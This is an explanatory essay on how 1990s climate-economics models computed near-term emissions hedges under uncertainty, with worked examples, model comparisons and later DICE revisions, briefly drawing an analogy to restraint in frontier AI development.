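# Near-term hedging in climate models and what it implies for frontier AI

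## What problem were the climate hedging models meant to solve?

Near-term hedging, in the economics of climate change, means choosing how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions over the next decade or two, before anyone knows how much damage warming will do. Around 1990, economists began building models that joined a simple economy to a simple climate. They assigned probabilities to mild and severe outcomes and looked for the hedge, the action today with the lowest average cost across all of them. Most of the modellers arrived at a moderate hedge that combined a small carbon price (a charge per ton of emissions) that rises over time, money for research, and readiness to change course. A similar question has since come up about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Whether the climate reasoning helps answer it depends on the assumptions behind that reasoning.

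### A pollutant that accumulates

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, so its harm depends on the accumulated amount rather than on one year's emissions. *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (Webster, 2000) uses the usual contrast of noise, which doesn't accumulate and is harmful only while it lasts. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, some for hundreds or thousands of years, so their concentration changes slowly and reflects decades of emissions.

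The Yale economist William Nordhaus reduced this to two equations. With the values that Nordhaus (1991), in *To Slow or Not to Slow*, settled on, they are:

- yearly change in M = 0.5 × E − 0.005 × M
- yearly change in T = 0.02 × (T* − T)

E is the year's emissions, M is the stock of gas that human activity has added to the atmosphere, T is the warming so far, and T* is the warming that M would eventually cause if it stayed constant. In these equations, half of what people emit stays in the air, and the deep ocean then takes up half a percent of the excess each year, which gives an average stay of 200 years. Each year the temperature moves 2% of the way from T to T*, a mean lag of 50 years. Together, the equations imply that the extra warming from a single year's emissions peaks a little over ninety years later. That figure is uncertain because it depends on the lag, and the estimates of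 the lag available to Nordhaus ranged from 6 to 95 years.

This slowness could support arguments both for waiting and for acting. One year's emissions add little to a large stock, so a short delay in cutting them barely changes the temperature. But a society that finds out in 2020 that it has emitted too much since 1990 cannot remove that gas by cutting emissions to zero.

### Act now, or wait and see

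On 17 April 1990, President George H.W. Bush opened a White House conference on global change. In his speech, he described two scientists who had appeared on a television talk show that Sunday (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). One thought the Earth could be nine degrees Fahrenheit warmer by the end of the next century. The other saw no evidence of rapid change and feared that the country would impoverish itself waiting for a warming that never came. "What we need are facts," Bush said, and he asked Congress for 60% more funding for federal research on global change. Klaus Töpfer, the West German environment minister, answered that gaps in knowledge did not excuse inaction (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Calls for More Study of Warming*, 1990).

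The cost of acting was also disputed. Bush's side estimated that cutting American carbon dioxide emissions by 20% would cost 200 billion dollars a year. In an April column, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) gave the critics' reply that the economic models behind that figure were far shakier than the climate models Bush distrusted, and that the cut would probably save money. In December the US Department of Energy estimated that cuts like those several European countries had adopted would cost up to 95 billion dollars a year and double the price of gasoline (*Greenhouse Gas Curbs Costly, U.S. Study Finds*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). By then the European Community was pressing for a treaty that would hold emissions at their then-current level by the end of the decade, and the United States was resisting.

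Scientists made similar arguments. *Should we wait for more data* (Webster and Jacoby, 2000) points to a 1991 exchange in *Eos*, the newspaper of the American Geophysical Union, over whether to act or wait. Nearly ten years later, *Uncertainty and Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (Webster, 2000) still described the debate as deadlocked. One camp held that the effects of warming were too uncertain to justify any policy until people had learned more, while the other held that precautions could not wait because warming was irreversible.

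Each camp was worried about a real mistake. A country might spend heavily on a problem that turned out to be mild, or do too little about one that turned out to be severe. But neither camp said how much to do. "Act now" could mean anything from a trivial tax to closing every coal plant, and "wait" left open what to do in the meantime. Economists changed the question from whether to act to how much to do.

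### What the models contain

*Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, a 1992 book on the costs of limiting emissions by Alan Manne of Stanford University and Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute, treated early cuts as an insurance premium against a loss that might never happen. The institute was the research organisation of the American electric utilities, which burned a great deal of coal. That is a reason to examine the work's cost assumptions closely, though the affiliation alone does not make them wrong. Nordhaus approached the same problem through economic growth theory. Mort Webster of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later asked whether the prospect of learning more should change what one does today.

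They compared policies using integrated assessment models, which link an economy, its emissions, the climate and the damage from warming. According to the NBER's *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, these models grew out of energy models, which economists were already comparing in the 1970s. The LSE (2018) credits Nordhaus with the first one to cover both the economy and the climate. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate Change* (2018), Nordhaus drew the links as a circle. Economic growth brings emissions, which raise greenhouse gas concentrations and temperature. The warmer climate lowers corn yields and floods coasts, and governments respond with policies that reduce emissions.

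Comparing climate policies requires estimates of what it costs to cut emissions. Nordhaus reviewed more than a dozen estimates for carbon dioxide, which often differed by a factor of two or three but showed the same general pattern. The first cuts are almost free, because when emitting is free there are always some emissions that hardly benefit anyone. The cost climbs once total greenhouse gas emissions have been cut by about 10%. Halving emissions would have cost almost 200 billion dollars a year in the world economy of 1989, or around 1% of world output, and more if governments designed the rules badly or rushed the cuts.

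The other side of the comparison is the damage function, which converts warming into lost output. Nordhaus admitted that he had little evidence for his. He called the subject *terra incognita* and drew the damage curve as a wavy line because nobody knew its shape. To estimate the damage, he sorted the American economy by exposure to the weather. About 3% of output came from highly sensitive activities such as farming, forestry and fishing, another 10% from moderately sensitive ones, and 87% from work that climate hardly affects. For a doubling of carbon dioxide and 3°C of warming, the effects he could price added up to a loss of about 0.25% of national income. He raised this to 1% to allow for effects he could not measure, described that adjustment as purely ad hoc, and added a hunch that the total would not exceed 2%. He extrapolated from the United States to the rest of the world, but noted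 that small, poor countries might suffer severely.

The damage function is the weakest part of the model. It caps damage at 2% of output, which excludes a catastrophe, so a calculation that uses it cannot justify spending much to avoid one. Nordhaus also assumed that damage rises linearly with the concentration of greenhouse gas, although he thought it more plausible that each further step of warming does more damage than the last.

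Integrated assessment models of this kind assume a single planner who sets emissions for the whole world and adds up everyone's welfare, now and later, in one sum. In DICE, which Nordhaus built after the 1991 paper, the planner's two controls are how much of its income the world saves and how much it cuts emissions, according to EDHEC, a French business school. The best policy is the pair of paths that makes the sum largest. No such planner exists, and the model leaves out countries that rely on their neighbours to cut emissions and governments that reverse their predecessors' policies. The result is therefore a standard for judging real policies, not a forecast of them.

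### Discounting

The planner adds up costs that fall now and damage that falls a century from now, and discounting puts them on one scale. Richels and three co-authors gave an example in 1996. Suppose capital earns 5% a year after inflation and removing a ton of carbon costs $100 in any year. Removing the ton in 1996 would take the full $100, but someone willing to wait until 2020 would need to set aside only $31, because that sum would grow to $100 by then (31 × 1.05²⁴ ≈ 100).

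The example shows why modellers who spread a fixed total of emissions over fifty years scheduled many of the cuts late. It assumes that a later removal is as good as an earlier one, which is roughly true of a stock pollutant, where the total matters more than the timing. It also assumes that somebody invests the 31 dollars, or at least leaves the future richer by that much. Richels and his co-authors warned that this did not justify putting off the cuts indefinitely, because the total was finite and continued delay would soon use it up.

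Applied to damage, the same arithmetic becomes severe. At 5% a year, a loss of 100 dollars a century from now counts for 76 cents today. At 1% it counts for 37 dollars. Economists usually build the rate from two parts:

r = ρ + η × h

Here h is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Their product reduces the weight given to a dollar that goes to wealthier descendants. The remaining term, ρ, is the pure rate of time preference, which discounts later welfare merely because it is later. Setting ρ is a matter of moral judgement as much as measurement, and Nordhaus called the choice of discount rate thorny.

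Nordhaus also showed how much the estimated harm from emissions depends on the discount rate. In his 1991 model, damage grows along with the economy, so its present value depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If a doubling of carbon dioxide costs 1% of world output and the gap is zero, a ton of carbon emitted today does $33 of harm in present value, in 1989 prices. With the same physics and damage, the harm falls to $7.33 if the gap is one percentage point and $1.22 if it is four points, which Nordhaus thought close to actual returns in rich countries. He used the one-point gap for his main estimate.

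### The driver in the fog

Manne compared the climate problem to driving on a foggy road. The driver wants to reach the destination quickly, but a sensible speed depends on how far ahead he can see and how fast he can brake. The destination is prosperity, the visibility is what scientists can tell about warming and its damage, and the brakes are the speed at which an economy can replace its power plants, buildings and vehicles. Manne added that a driver allows for bad possibilities according to how likely they are and how much harm a sudden correction would do, rather than setting his speed as if the brakes will fail.

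The comparison explains why the deadlock of 1990 was partly a false one. A driver in fog can slow down without stopping, then adjust his speed again as the view improves. Manne and Richels (1995), in *The Greenhouse Debate*, similarly described the policy maker's task as finding a strategy that balances the risks of waiting against the risks of premature action. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, observed that nobody has to decide today what the world will do in 2050, only what to do now, since later decisions can take account of later knowledge. Manne called this "act then learn", and the modellers drew it as a decision tree with a date at which the uncertainty is resolved.

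Comparing climate policy to driving in fog beside a drop understates the danger in one respect. A car is out of danger once it stops, but the gas an economy has emitted stays in the atmosphere after emissions stop, and by Nordhaus's equations the temperature may keep rising for decades. People who accept the comparison can still disagree about how fast to drive, because they disagree about how thick the fog is, how well the brakes work or how dangerous the drop is.

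### The question about frontier AI

Developers and governments now face a choice with some of the same features. Restraint in building and releasing frontier AI would immediately delay products, rule out some uses in medicine or science, divert money and skilled people to safeguards, and perhaps let a rival take the lead. Well-informed people disagree about whether the catastrophe that restraint would guard against is a serious possibility or a remote one. As in 1990, people hope that a few more years of research and experience will show who is right.

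The problem is deciding how much to give up now to reduce a catastrophic risk that nobody can yet measure. People expect to know more later, but by then it may be too late to change course.

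## How does a model compute the best action before uncertainty resolves?

A planner who expects to know more later makes one decision before the new information arrives and another after it. The best first decision depends on what the second will be. Economists represent this problem as a decision tree, which sets out decisions and discoveries in the order they happen, and solve it by backward induction, which starts with the last decisions and works back to the first.

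### Two decision trees

Manne drew two trees for the same climate problem. In each, a square marks a point where people act, and a circle marks a point where they learn which of two states the world is in, favourable or unfavourable.

- Learn then act: people find out the state → they make all their decisions, from 2000 onwards.
- Act then learn: people make their decisions up to 2020 → they find out the state → they make their later decisions.

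The learn-then-act tree splits before anyone has acted, so it gives two complete plans, a relaxed one for the favourable state and a strict one for the unfavourable state. Nobody in the 1990s could know which plan to pick, but the tree is still useful as a comparison.

In the act-then-learn tree, people spend about twenty years choosing power plants and energy-saving measures without knowing how much carbon emissions matter. Because they cannot yet tell which of the two states they are in, their decisions must be the same in both through 2020 and can differ only afterward. The hedge is the best set of decisions for that first period.

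The carbon taxes in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (Yohe, 1996), calculated for a middling path of emissions, show how the two trees differ. If people had known from 1995 that they were in the ordinary state, the best tax in 2020 would have been about $8 per ton of carbon, in 1990 dollars. If they had known that they were in the extreme state, with an unusually sensitive climate and unusually high damage, it would have been $121. Yohe then gave the extreme state a probability of 0.25% and let people find out in 2020 which state they were in. The best tax in 2020 was then about $14 in either state. By 2030 it had fallen to $11 on the ordinary branch and risen to $210 on the extreme one. If people had known since 1995 that they were in the extreme state, the best tax in 2030 would have been $163. The tax is higher when they learn in 2020 because they start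 late.

### Solving from the end

A planner cannot judge a first action without knowing what it will lead to, and that depends on a later decision that nobody has made yet. Backward induction gets round this by working out the later decision first, for every situation in which the planner might have to make it. For a problem with two decisions, Webster sets out the procedure in steps that amount to the following:

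1. Take one possible first action and one possible state. Find the later action that costs least, given both. Repeat this for every first action and every state.
2. For each first action, average the later costs from step 1, weighting each state by its probability, and add the cost of the first action itself.
3. Choose the first action with the lowest total.

Write x₁ for emissions now, x₂ for emissions later and θ for the state of the world. C₁ and C₂ are the costs in the two periods, including any damage from warming, and E is the average over the possible states. Then the steps are:

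- later cost: V(x₁, θ) = the minimum over x₂ of C₂(x₁, x₂, θ)
- first decision: choose x₁ to minimise E[C₁(x₁, θ) + V(x₁, θ)]

The planner chooses x₂ separately for each θ to minimise the later cost, because the state is known by then. The planner has to choose x₁ before learning θ, so x₁ is the same for every state. In Webster's comparison case, nobody learns anything between the two decisions, so x₂ is also the same for every state.

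### An example with numbers

Suppose the world will need to cut its emissions by a total of 10 units with probability p, and otherwise will not need to cut them at all. The planner cuts an amount a now and learns afterwards which case is true.

Cutting a units now costs a². If the remaining 10 − a units prove necessary, cutting them later costs k × (10 − a)², where k is the catch-up cost. When k is 1, a late cut costs the same as an early cut of the same size. When k is 10, it costs ten times as much, perhaps because owners have to scrap new power plants. Because the amounts are squared, each further unit costs more than the one before, as in the cost estimates that Nordhaus reviewed.

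The later decision is easy. In the good state the planner does nothing more and pays nothing more. In the bad state the planner cuts the remaining 10 − a. Averaging over the two states and adding the cost of the first cut gives:

expected cost = a² + p × k × (10 − a)²

Cutting slightly more now raises the first term at a rate of 2a and lowers the second at a rate of 2pk(10 − a). Extra cutting is worthwhile until the two rates are equal, so the best hedge is:

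a = 10pk / (1 + pk)

With p = 0.2 and k = 1, this gives a = 2/1.2, or 1.67 units. The early cut costs 2.8. A further cut of 8.33 units, at a cost of 69.4, is needed with probability 0.2, which adds 13.9 on average. The total expected cost is 16.7.

Waiting (a = 0) costs nothing now and 100 later if the bad state occurs, or 20 on average. A planner who acted as if the bad state were certain would cut 5 now and 5 later, since two cuts of 5 cost 50 while a single cut of 10 costs 100. The first cut costs 25 whether or not it is needed, and the second adds 5 on average. With these numbers, preparing fully for the worst therefore has an expected cost of 30, which is more than the cost of waiting. Even the best hedge costs more than the average of 10 that the planner would pay if they knew the state before the first cut.

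### How the hedge depends on p and k

The formula contains p and k only as a product. When pk = 1, the best early cut is half of the total, whether the bad state has an even chance and a catch-up cost of 2 or a one-in-a-hundred chance and a catch-up cost of 100. Two people who agree on the probability of the bad state can therefore want very different hedges if they disagree about the catch-up cost.

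With Yohe's probability of 0.0025, or one in 400, and k still at 1, the hedge shrinks almost to zero, at 0.025 units. Its expected cost is 0.249, against 0.25 for waiting, a difference too small to detect in practice.

The figure of 0.0025 is open to question because it assumes that two risks are independent. As Yohe explains, the extreme state combined a very sensitive climate with very high damage from a given warming. Surveys of experts supplied a range for each, and the modellers took the worst 5% of each range. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 5% times 5%, or 0.25%. If they always occurred together, it would be 5%. Using 5% raises the hedge in the example about nineteenfold, to 0.48 units, and raises the 2020 tax in Yohe's own model from $14 to $25.

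A lower probability also shrinks the hedge only if the disaster does not get bigger as it gets rarer. If the bad state requires a total cut of T instead of 10, the hedge is T × pk/(1 + pk). Suppose the bad state is half as likely as before but requires twice the cut, so p = 0.1 and T = 20. The average cut needed is still 2 units, but the hedge rises slightly, from 1.67 to 1.82, because a very large late cut is so expensive.

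Raising the catch-up cost has a stronger effect. With p back at 0.2 and T at 10, raising k to 10 increases the hedge from 1.67 to 6.67, two thirds of the total. Waiting then has an expected cost of 200, compared with 66.7 for the hedge. At k = 100 the hedge is 9.52, and it approaches the full 10 as late correction becomes impossible. The hedge approaches 10 for any probability above zero, but at a probability of one in 400, k has to reach 400 before even half of the cut should be made now.

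Discounting has the opposite effect, and k can include it too. In the example from Richels et al., a dollar spent 24 years later counted as 31 cents at a 5% discount rate. Applying the same discount here reduces k from 1 to 0.31 and the hedge from 1.67 to 0.58.

### Why neither averaging nor assuming the worst works

With p = 0.2 and k = 1, the best hedge cuts more now than the probability-weighted average of the two certain plans. The plan for the good state cuts nothing now and the plan for the bad state cuts 5 units, so the average is 1 unit. At that level, cutting slightly more costs 2 per unit and saves 3.6 per unit in expected later costs. Stopping at 1 unit gives an expected cost of 17.2, compared with 16.7 for the best hedge.

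The average falls short because the two errors are not equally expensive. A planner who cuts too little has to make a large, costly cut later. A planner who cuts too much has wasted the early spending but pays nothing further. The average would be exactly right if an unnecessary cut had to be reversed at a cost of k × a², because the costs of the two errors would then have the same shape. That would be a case of certainty equivalence. Hansen and Sargent explain in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that this property lets a planner solve the problem as if the future were known and then replace the unknown values with the best forecast. It holds when the objective is quadratic and the equations that link one period to the next are linear. In the example, the later cost is quadratic in the bad state and always zero in the good one, so certainty equivalence does not hold.

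Economists studying climate policy have often run a model many times, each time with a different value for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), and taken the average of the resulting policies as the best policy under uncertainty. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that the policymaker in each run knows the true value, and only the economist running the model is uncertain. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, likewise describe the method as resolving all uncertainty before the first period. The method produces an average of learn-then-act plans, and according to Lemoine and Rudik it can even get the direction of uncertainty's effect wrong.

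Lemoine and Rudik also work out when the average would be correct in a simple two-period climate model. Later emissions would have to be the same as if the policymaker had known the truth all along, and people would have to have no desire to save more when their future becomes riskier. Lemoine and Rudik think the first condition is unlikely to hold, and the standard descriptions of people's preferences, including those in integrated assessment models, violate the second.

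The worst-case plan goes wrong more simply, by ignoring p, the probability of the bad state. It cuts 5 units now whether p is 20% or 0.25%.

Morris, Srikrishnan and colleagues, in *Hedging Strategies*, tested the same four approaches in a model of the American economy. Their planner first decides how much of the country's new electricity should come from carbon-free sources, which initially cost 50% more than fossil fuels, and how far to cut emissions in the meantime. The planner learns only afterwards how strict a limit the power sector must meet for its total emissions between 2015 and 2030. The limit could require any cut from zero to 40%, with every value equally likely. The table compares their results with those of the example, with p = 0.2 throughout.

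| Plan | Example, k = 1: cut now (expected cost) | Example, k = 10: cut now (expected cost) | Morris and colleagues: carbon-free share of new electricity (expected cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hedge | 1.67 (16.7) | 6.67 (66.7) | 20% ($134 billion) |
| Plan for the average case | 1 (17.2) | 1.82 (137) | 5% ($181 billion) |
| Wait and see | 0 (20) | 0 (200) | 5% ($256 billion) |
| Plan for the worst case | 5 (30) | 9.09 (84) | 50% ($179 billion) |

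The electricity results look more like the example in which catching up is expensive. Waiting is the worst plan by a wide margin, and preparing for the worst case does about as well as planning for the average. Waiting does so badly because, if the limit turns out to be strict, owners have to leave coal and gas plants idle, and the country loses 0.9% of total consumption. If the country instead builds carbon-free plants that it turns out not to need, it loses only 0.2%, because the plants are cheap to run and it still uses them.

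Morris and colleagues also varied how fast the carbon-free share could grow between the two periods, which is close to varying k. When the share could rise by at most 30 percentage points, the best early share was 20%. When it could rise by 70 points, the best early share was 5%, the minimum required in the model to keep later growth possible. They also made extreme emissions limits more or less likely while keeping the average limit the same. The best early share rose from 5% with the narrowest range of outcomes to 29% with the widest, a much larger change than in the example when the disaster became rarer but bigger. Morris and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact figures, because nobody has an objective source for the probabilities of future emissions limits and they tried several illustrative ones instead.

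### What the example leaves out

In the example, the planner must complete the cut of 10 in the bad state, whatever it costs. This is why the hedge approaches 10 as late action becomes impossible, even when the bad state is very unlikely. A real society could instead give up on the target and live with the damage. Suppose that late cuts are impossible and that missing the target by any amount causes a loss L. The planner can cut all 10 units now for 100, or do nothing and lose L with probability p. The full cut is worth making only if L exceeds 500 when p is 0.2, or 40,000 when p is one in 400. Below those figures, the best early cut is zero. An argument for early cuts based on the impossibility of late action therefore also has to show how bad the damage would be, which was the least understood part of the climate models.

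The planner in the example also learns everything at once, on a fixed date and at no cost, which is a common simplification. Parson and Karwat write in *Sequential climate change policy* that studies of climate decisions have mostly looked at two decisions at fixed times. Webster argues that two periods are enough to show the general effect of later learning on the first decision, but he too leaves out paid research and learning from observing the climate. Lemoine and Rudik describe a version in which the policymaker observes a new temperature each period and uses it to revise an estimate of climate sensitivity. Because temperature also varies naturally, no single reading is enough to determine the sensitivity.

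Backward induction still works when learning is gradual, but the planner has to apply it at every step:

value now = the maximum, over today's emissions, of [welfare this period + β × expected value next period]

Here β is the discount factor, the weight on welfare one period later. This equation, called the Bellman equation, is hard to solve because the planner needs next period's value for every combination of temperature and knowledge that might arise. A full model also includes the stock of capital and the amount of carbon in the air, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with each addition. Morris and colleagues used only two decision stages and a simple model of the economy because solving the problem takes tens of thousands of runs. Even so, they could solve it exactly only for a coarse set of choices and emissions limits. They approximated the answer for the full continuous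 range of both by sampling possible paths.

The last simplification is that a single planner pays for both the early and the late cut. Manne and Richels expected international negotiators to care a great deal about how the costs and the damage were distributed across regions. Suppose a country has to pay the whole cost of an early cut but only half the cost of catching up, because others would share it. For that country, k is in effect 0.5 instead of 1, so it cuts 0.91 units now, although the best cut for everyone together is 1.67.

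## How much early action did the climate models recommend?

In most of the models from the mid-1990s, the best carbon price for the year 2000 was $5 to $10 per ton of carbon, or about $1.40 to $2.70 per ton of carbon dioxide. A gallon of gasoline contains roughly 2.4 kilograms of carbon, so even the higher price would have added less than three cents to its cost. The carbon price would rise over time, but world emissions would keep growing until at least 2020.

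These figures come from a comparison of seven models that weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. When economists instead set a limit on warming, they sometimes found that much deeper early cuts were cheapest.

### A moderate or an aggressive first decade

In *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992) compared two plans for 1992 to 2002. People only save energy under the moderate plan, but also start switching to other fuels under the aggressive one. After 2002, both plans follow the cheapest path that keeps warming below a chosen limit.

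Which plan was cheaper depended on the warming limit and on climate sensitivity. The moderate start was cheaper for any limit above 2.9°C if the sensitivity was 4.5°C, above 2.1°C if it was 2.5°C, above 1.5°C if it was 1.5°C, and above 0.9°C if it was 0.5°C. For a 2°C limit, the aggressive start was therefore cheaper at the two higher sensitivities and the moderate start at the two lower ones. For a 3°C limit, the moderate start was cheaper in all four cases.

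This calculation doesn't use the unreliable damage estimates, but it doesn't show which limit to choose, and people who wanted different limits would still disagree about what to do in the first decade.

### Seven models, one bad case

The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brings modelling teams together to run the same scenarios. In its fourteenth study (EMF-14), seven teams calculated how to hedge against an unlikely but very harmful outcome. Manne summarised their results in 1996. The models included Nordhaus's DICE, Manne and Richels's MERGE, and others by Hammitt and Yohe.

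The teams wanted a bad case that all seven models could handle. They chose two unknowns, climate sensitivity and the damage from a given amount of warming, because both could change decisions before 2020 and surveys of experts had already covered them. They left out economic growth because different growth rates later in the century would have little effect on emissions before 2020.

The bad values, taken from the worst 5% of the experts' ranges, added 2.3°C to each model's climate sensitivity and multiplied its damage by 7.8. In Yohe's model, this raised the sensitivity from 2.5°C to 4.8°C and the loss caused by 3°C of warming from 1.6% to about 12.5% of world output.

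The teams began with the learn-then-act comparison. In the ordinary case, emissions on the best path rose, on average, throughout the twenty-first century. High sensitivity alone made little difference, with emissions still rising for fifty years. Only high damage made it worthwhile to stabilise or cut emissions within a few decades. In a typical model, the carbon price for 2000 was about $10 in the ordinary case and ten times as much when sensitivity and damage were both high.

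The teams then ran the act-then-learn version, in which the doubly bad case has a probability of 0.25% and the outcome becomes known just after 2020. The average hedge stayed close to the path for the ordinary case, which somewhat surprised Manne. World emissions grew before 2020 under the hedges from all seven models, with growth ranging from modest in DIAM to substantial in DICE.

The carbon price fell slightly if the news in 2020 was good, but if the news was bad, the price jumped above $100 per ton of carbon, and above $1,000 in some models. Emissions then levelled off from mid-century in three models and fell to almost zero by 2100 in the other four.

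The case for a small early hedge depends on how easily an economy can cut emissions after bad news. In Yohe's model, if bad news arrives in 2020, emissions fall by a third in ten years, from 9.0 billion tons of carbon to 6.0 billion by 2030. The model allows this because firms choose their fuel use afresh each year at current prices, unconstrained by existing power plants. Catching up therefore costs little, which makes waiting look cheap. Manne accepted that people would disagree about whether such rapid cuts were realistic.

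### What the 0.25% did to the result

Yohe ran several versions of the exercise, which show how much the price depends on the probability. The table lists the 2020 prices given earlier alongside those from his cases with only one bad value, all in 1990 dollars per ton of carbon.

| Bad case | Probability | Carbon price in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $8.07 |
| High climate sensitivity only | 5% | $9.02 |
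| High damage only | 5% | $18.49 |
| Both | 0.25% | $13.71 |
| Both | 5% | $24.98 |
| Both | Certain | $120.73 |

Yohe's hedging prices are probably too high. In an optimal plan, the carbon price equals the expected harm from one more ton, so news can raise or lower the price but should not change it on average. With both bad values at 0.25%, the weighted average of his two possible prices for 2030 is $11.58, which is lower than the $13.71 charged in 2020. But in his fully informed plans for the same two states, prices rise by more than a third over those ten years.

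Working back from the 2030 prices gives a 2020 price of about $8 at a probability of 0.25% and about $14.50 at 5%. Yohe used an approximate method instead of a full optimisation, which may explain the gap.

The lower figures also fit the average of the seven models better. At a probability of 0.25%, the catastrophe adds almost nothing to the price. Nearly all of the $5 to $10 that most models gave for 2000 was the price of ordinary warming, which people should have paid even if they were sure the catastrophe was impossible. At 5%, the catastrophe nearly doubles the price. Even then, emissions in Yohe's model are well above their 1990 level in 2020, so the higher probability would not have turned the moderate hedge into a drastic one.

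Using 0.25% also left out most of the risk the experts had described. If the two risks are independent, there is a 4.75% chance of high damage with ordinary climate sensitivity, which the main comparison counted as part of the ordinary case. A tree with all four combinations would have given a larger hedge, because high damage raises the price a good deal even with ordinary climate sensitivity.

Yohe thought the case with a 5% chance of high damage alone was the most useful guide to policy, because he found it hard to think of reasons why a sensitive climate and high damage should go together. He suggested a price of $3.50 to $5 per ton of carbon in 2000, $9.50 to $12 in 2010 and $17 to $19 in 2020. These prices barely changed across most of the emissions paths he tried, but on the highest path the 2020 price was $28.

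### Manne's warning

Manne saw that readers might take the results as a case for doing nothing. "Delay should not be confused with inaction," he wrote. He wanted a modest carbon tax soon, energy savings that would pay for themselves, continued research on the climate and its effects, and development of cheaper low-carbon energy. An immediate cut in emissions was one option among several, and the task was to find the right mix.

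The seven models calculated only part of that mix. The results Manne reported covered emissions, concentrations, temperatures and carbon prices, so they included a figure for the tax but none for the research budget. The case for research rested on the abrupt turn after 2020. If bad news might then require the world to pay hundreds of dollars per ton, cheaper low-carbon energy would be worth a lot, and it would take years to develop. Governments that adopted the slow emissions path without the rest of the mix would not have been following Manne's advice.

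### Limits on warming call for more

A year after his first exercise, Yohe reached a very different conclusion with a closely related model in *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach* (1997). He took two sets of limits on warming from German researchers and asked what it would cost to stay within them, rather than weighing the cost of cuts against damage as he had before.

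The tighter set of limits came from a German government advisory body. It allowed at most 1.5°C of warming after 1997, at no more than 0.2°C per decade, and the permitted rate began to fall once the world had warmed by 0.5°C. The looser set allowed 2.5°C at the same maximum rate, which began to fall only after 1.5°C of warming. On the middle of Yohe's five emissions paths, warming without any policy would have reached 3.3°C by 2100. Staying within the looser limits required a carbon price of about $9 per ton in 1997, and the tighter limits required about $40.

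The planner in this exercise has to act before knowing which emissions path the world is on or which limits it will need to meet. By 2020, both are clear. Yohe compared the best early policy for each set of limits and calculated the expected cost across the five paths, in trillions of 1990 dollars at present value:

| Early policy | If the tighter limits prove necessary | If the looser limits prove enough |
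|---|---|---|
| Prepare for the tighter limits | 83.8 | 15.0 |
| Prepare for the looser limits | 101.7 | 14.8 |

Preparing for the tighter limits costs an extra $0.2 trillion if they prove unnecessary and saves $17.9 trillion if they are needed. Yohe wrote that preparing was the cheaper policy once the probability of tighter limits exceeded about 11%, but his published costs imply a threshold of just over 1%. Either way, a fairly small chance of needing the tighter limits was enough to justify holding emissions near their 1990 level until at least 2020. Yohe called this a startling hypothesis and thought his might be the first cost-based analysis to support such severe early cuts.

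The limit on the rate of warming accounts for much of the result because it takes effect early. A planner who only has to meet a limit for 2100 can emit more now and less later. A limit of 0.2°C per decade leaves little room for that, since warming has to stay within it every decade.

The result also depends heavily on the highest of the five emissions paths, which had a probability of 18%. If the world followed that path and needed the tighter limits, the planner who had prepared for them would pay $408 trillion instead of $500 trillion. This difference accounts for more than nine-tenths of the $17.9 trillion that preparing saves on average.

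But these sums are around twenty times the world's output in 1990. Governments facing such costs would probably abandon the limits and accept more warming, an option the model does not allow.

Yohe raised a similar doubt, pointing out that the researchers had set the limits without considering the cost of meeting them. The limits were based partly on a maximum sea-level rise of 30 centimetres. A rich country could protect or abandon its threatened coasts, while a poor one might find the same rise unbearable. He presented the result as something to test in more detailed models.

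The two exercises differ more in how they treat a bad outcome than in how they treat uncertainty. In the 1996 exercise, severe warming reduces output by some share, and the planner accepts that loss if preventing it would cost more, whereas the 1997 exercise forbids warming beyond the limit. Even with the doubly bad case included, the first exercise gave a price of $2.86 per ton of carbon for 2000, compared with $40 for 1997 in the second. A planner can justify the higher price only by showing that damage rises very sharply near the limit. Later work used models with tipping points to examine whether it does.

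### How the recommended price has risen

Economists now usually report the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton. It equals the best carbon price when emissions follow the best possible path, and is generally somewhat higher when policies are weak. Current estimates are per ton of carbon dioxide, but the figures from the 1990s are per ton of carbon and must be divided by 3.67 for comparison.

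Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, reran the 1992 version of DICE and changed it step by step into the 2016 version. The social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 rose from $4.54 to $30.98, in 2010 dollars. The 1992 version's figure equals about $8 per ton of carbon in 1989 dollars, close to the prices in the seven-model comparison.

The largest steps in the revision were:

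- a new carbon cycle, which leaves more of the emitted gas in the air: +66%
- higher damage from a given warming: +59%
- a change in how the model weighs the welfare of richer and later generations: +47%
- a higher estimate of current world output: +36%
- faster growth in productivity: +15%

These increases multiply, and with several smaller changes they raise the total almost sevenfold. The planner in the seven-model comparison hedged only against uncertainty about damage and climate sensitivity. Most of the later revision came from the other four changes in the list, which involve quantities the comparison had treated as known. Together, those four raise the price almost fourfold.

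The teams had left out economic growth, for example, because it would not change emissions much before 2020. But damage in DICE is a share of output, so it is larger in a richer future, and that raises the value of cutting a ton of emissions today. Nordhaus found that the estimate of world output in 2100 had risen about three and a half times since the early 1990s, partly because economists changed how they convert currencies.

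The recommended price has continued to rise. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the 2023 version of DICE, which puts the best price at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020, $59 in 2025 and $125 in 2050, in 2019 dollars. If governments continue their current policies, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $66 per ton. Adjusted for inflation, this is on the order of ten times what the 1992 version gave for the same period.

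Higher damage estimates explain much of the latest increase. A review of newer studies raised the estimated loss at 3°C of warming from 1.2% to 1.6% of output. Barrage and Nordhaus then added 1% for tipping points and 0.5% for effects that nobody had measured well, for a total of 3.1%. The 0.5% is a judgement, much like the adjustment Nordhaus made in 1991.

Discounting changed less. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023, working-paper version) puts the average discount rate for this century at 3.9%, down from 4.2% in the 2016 model.

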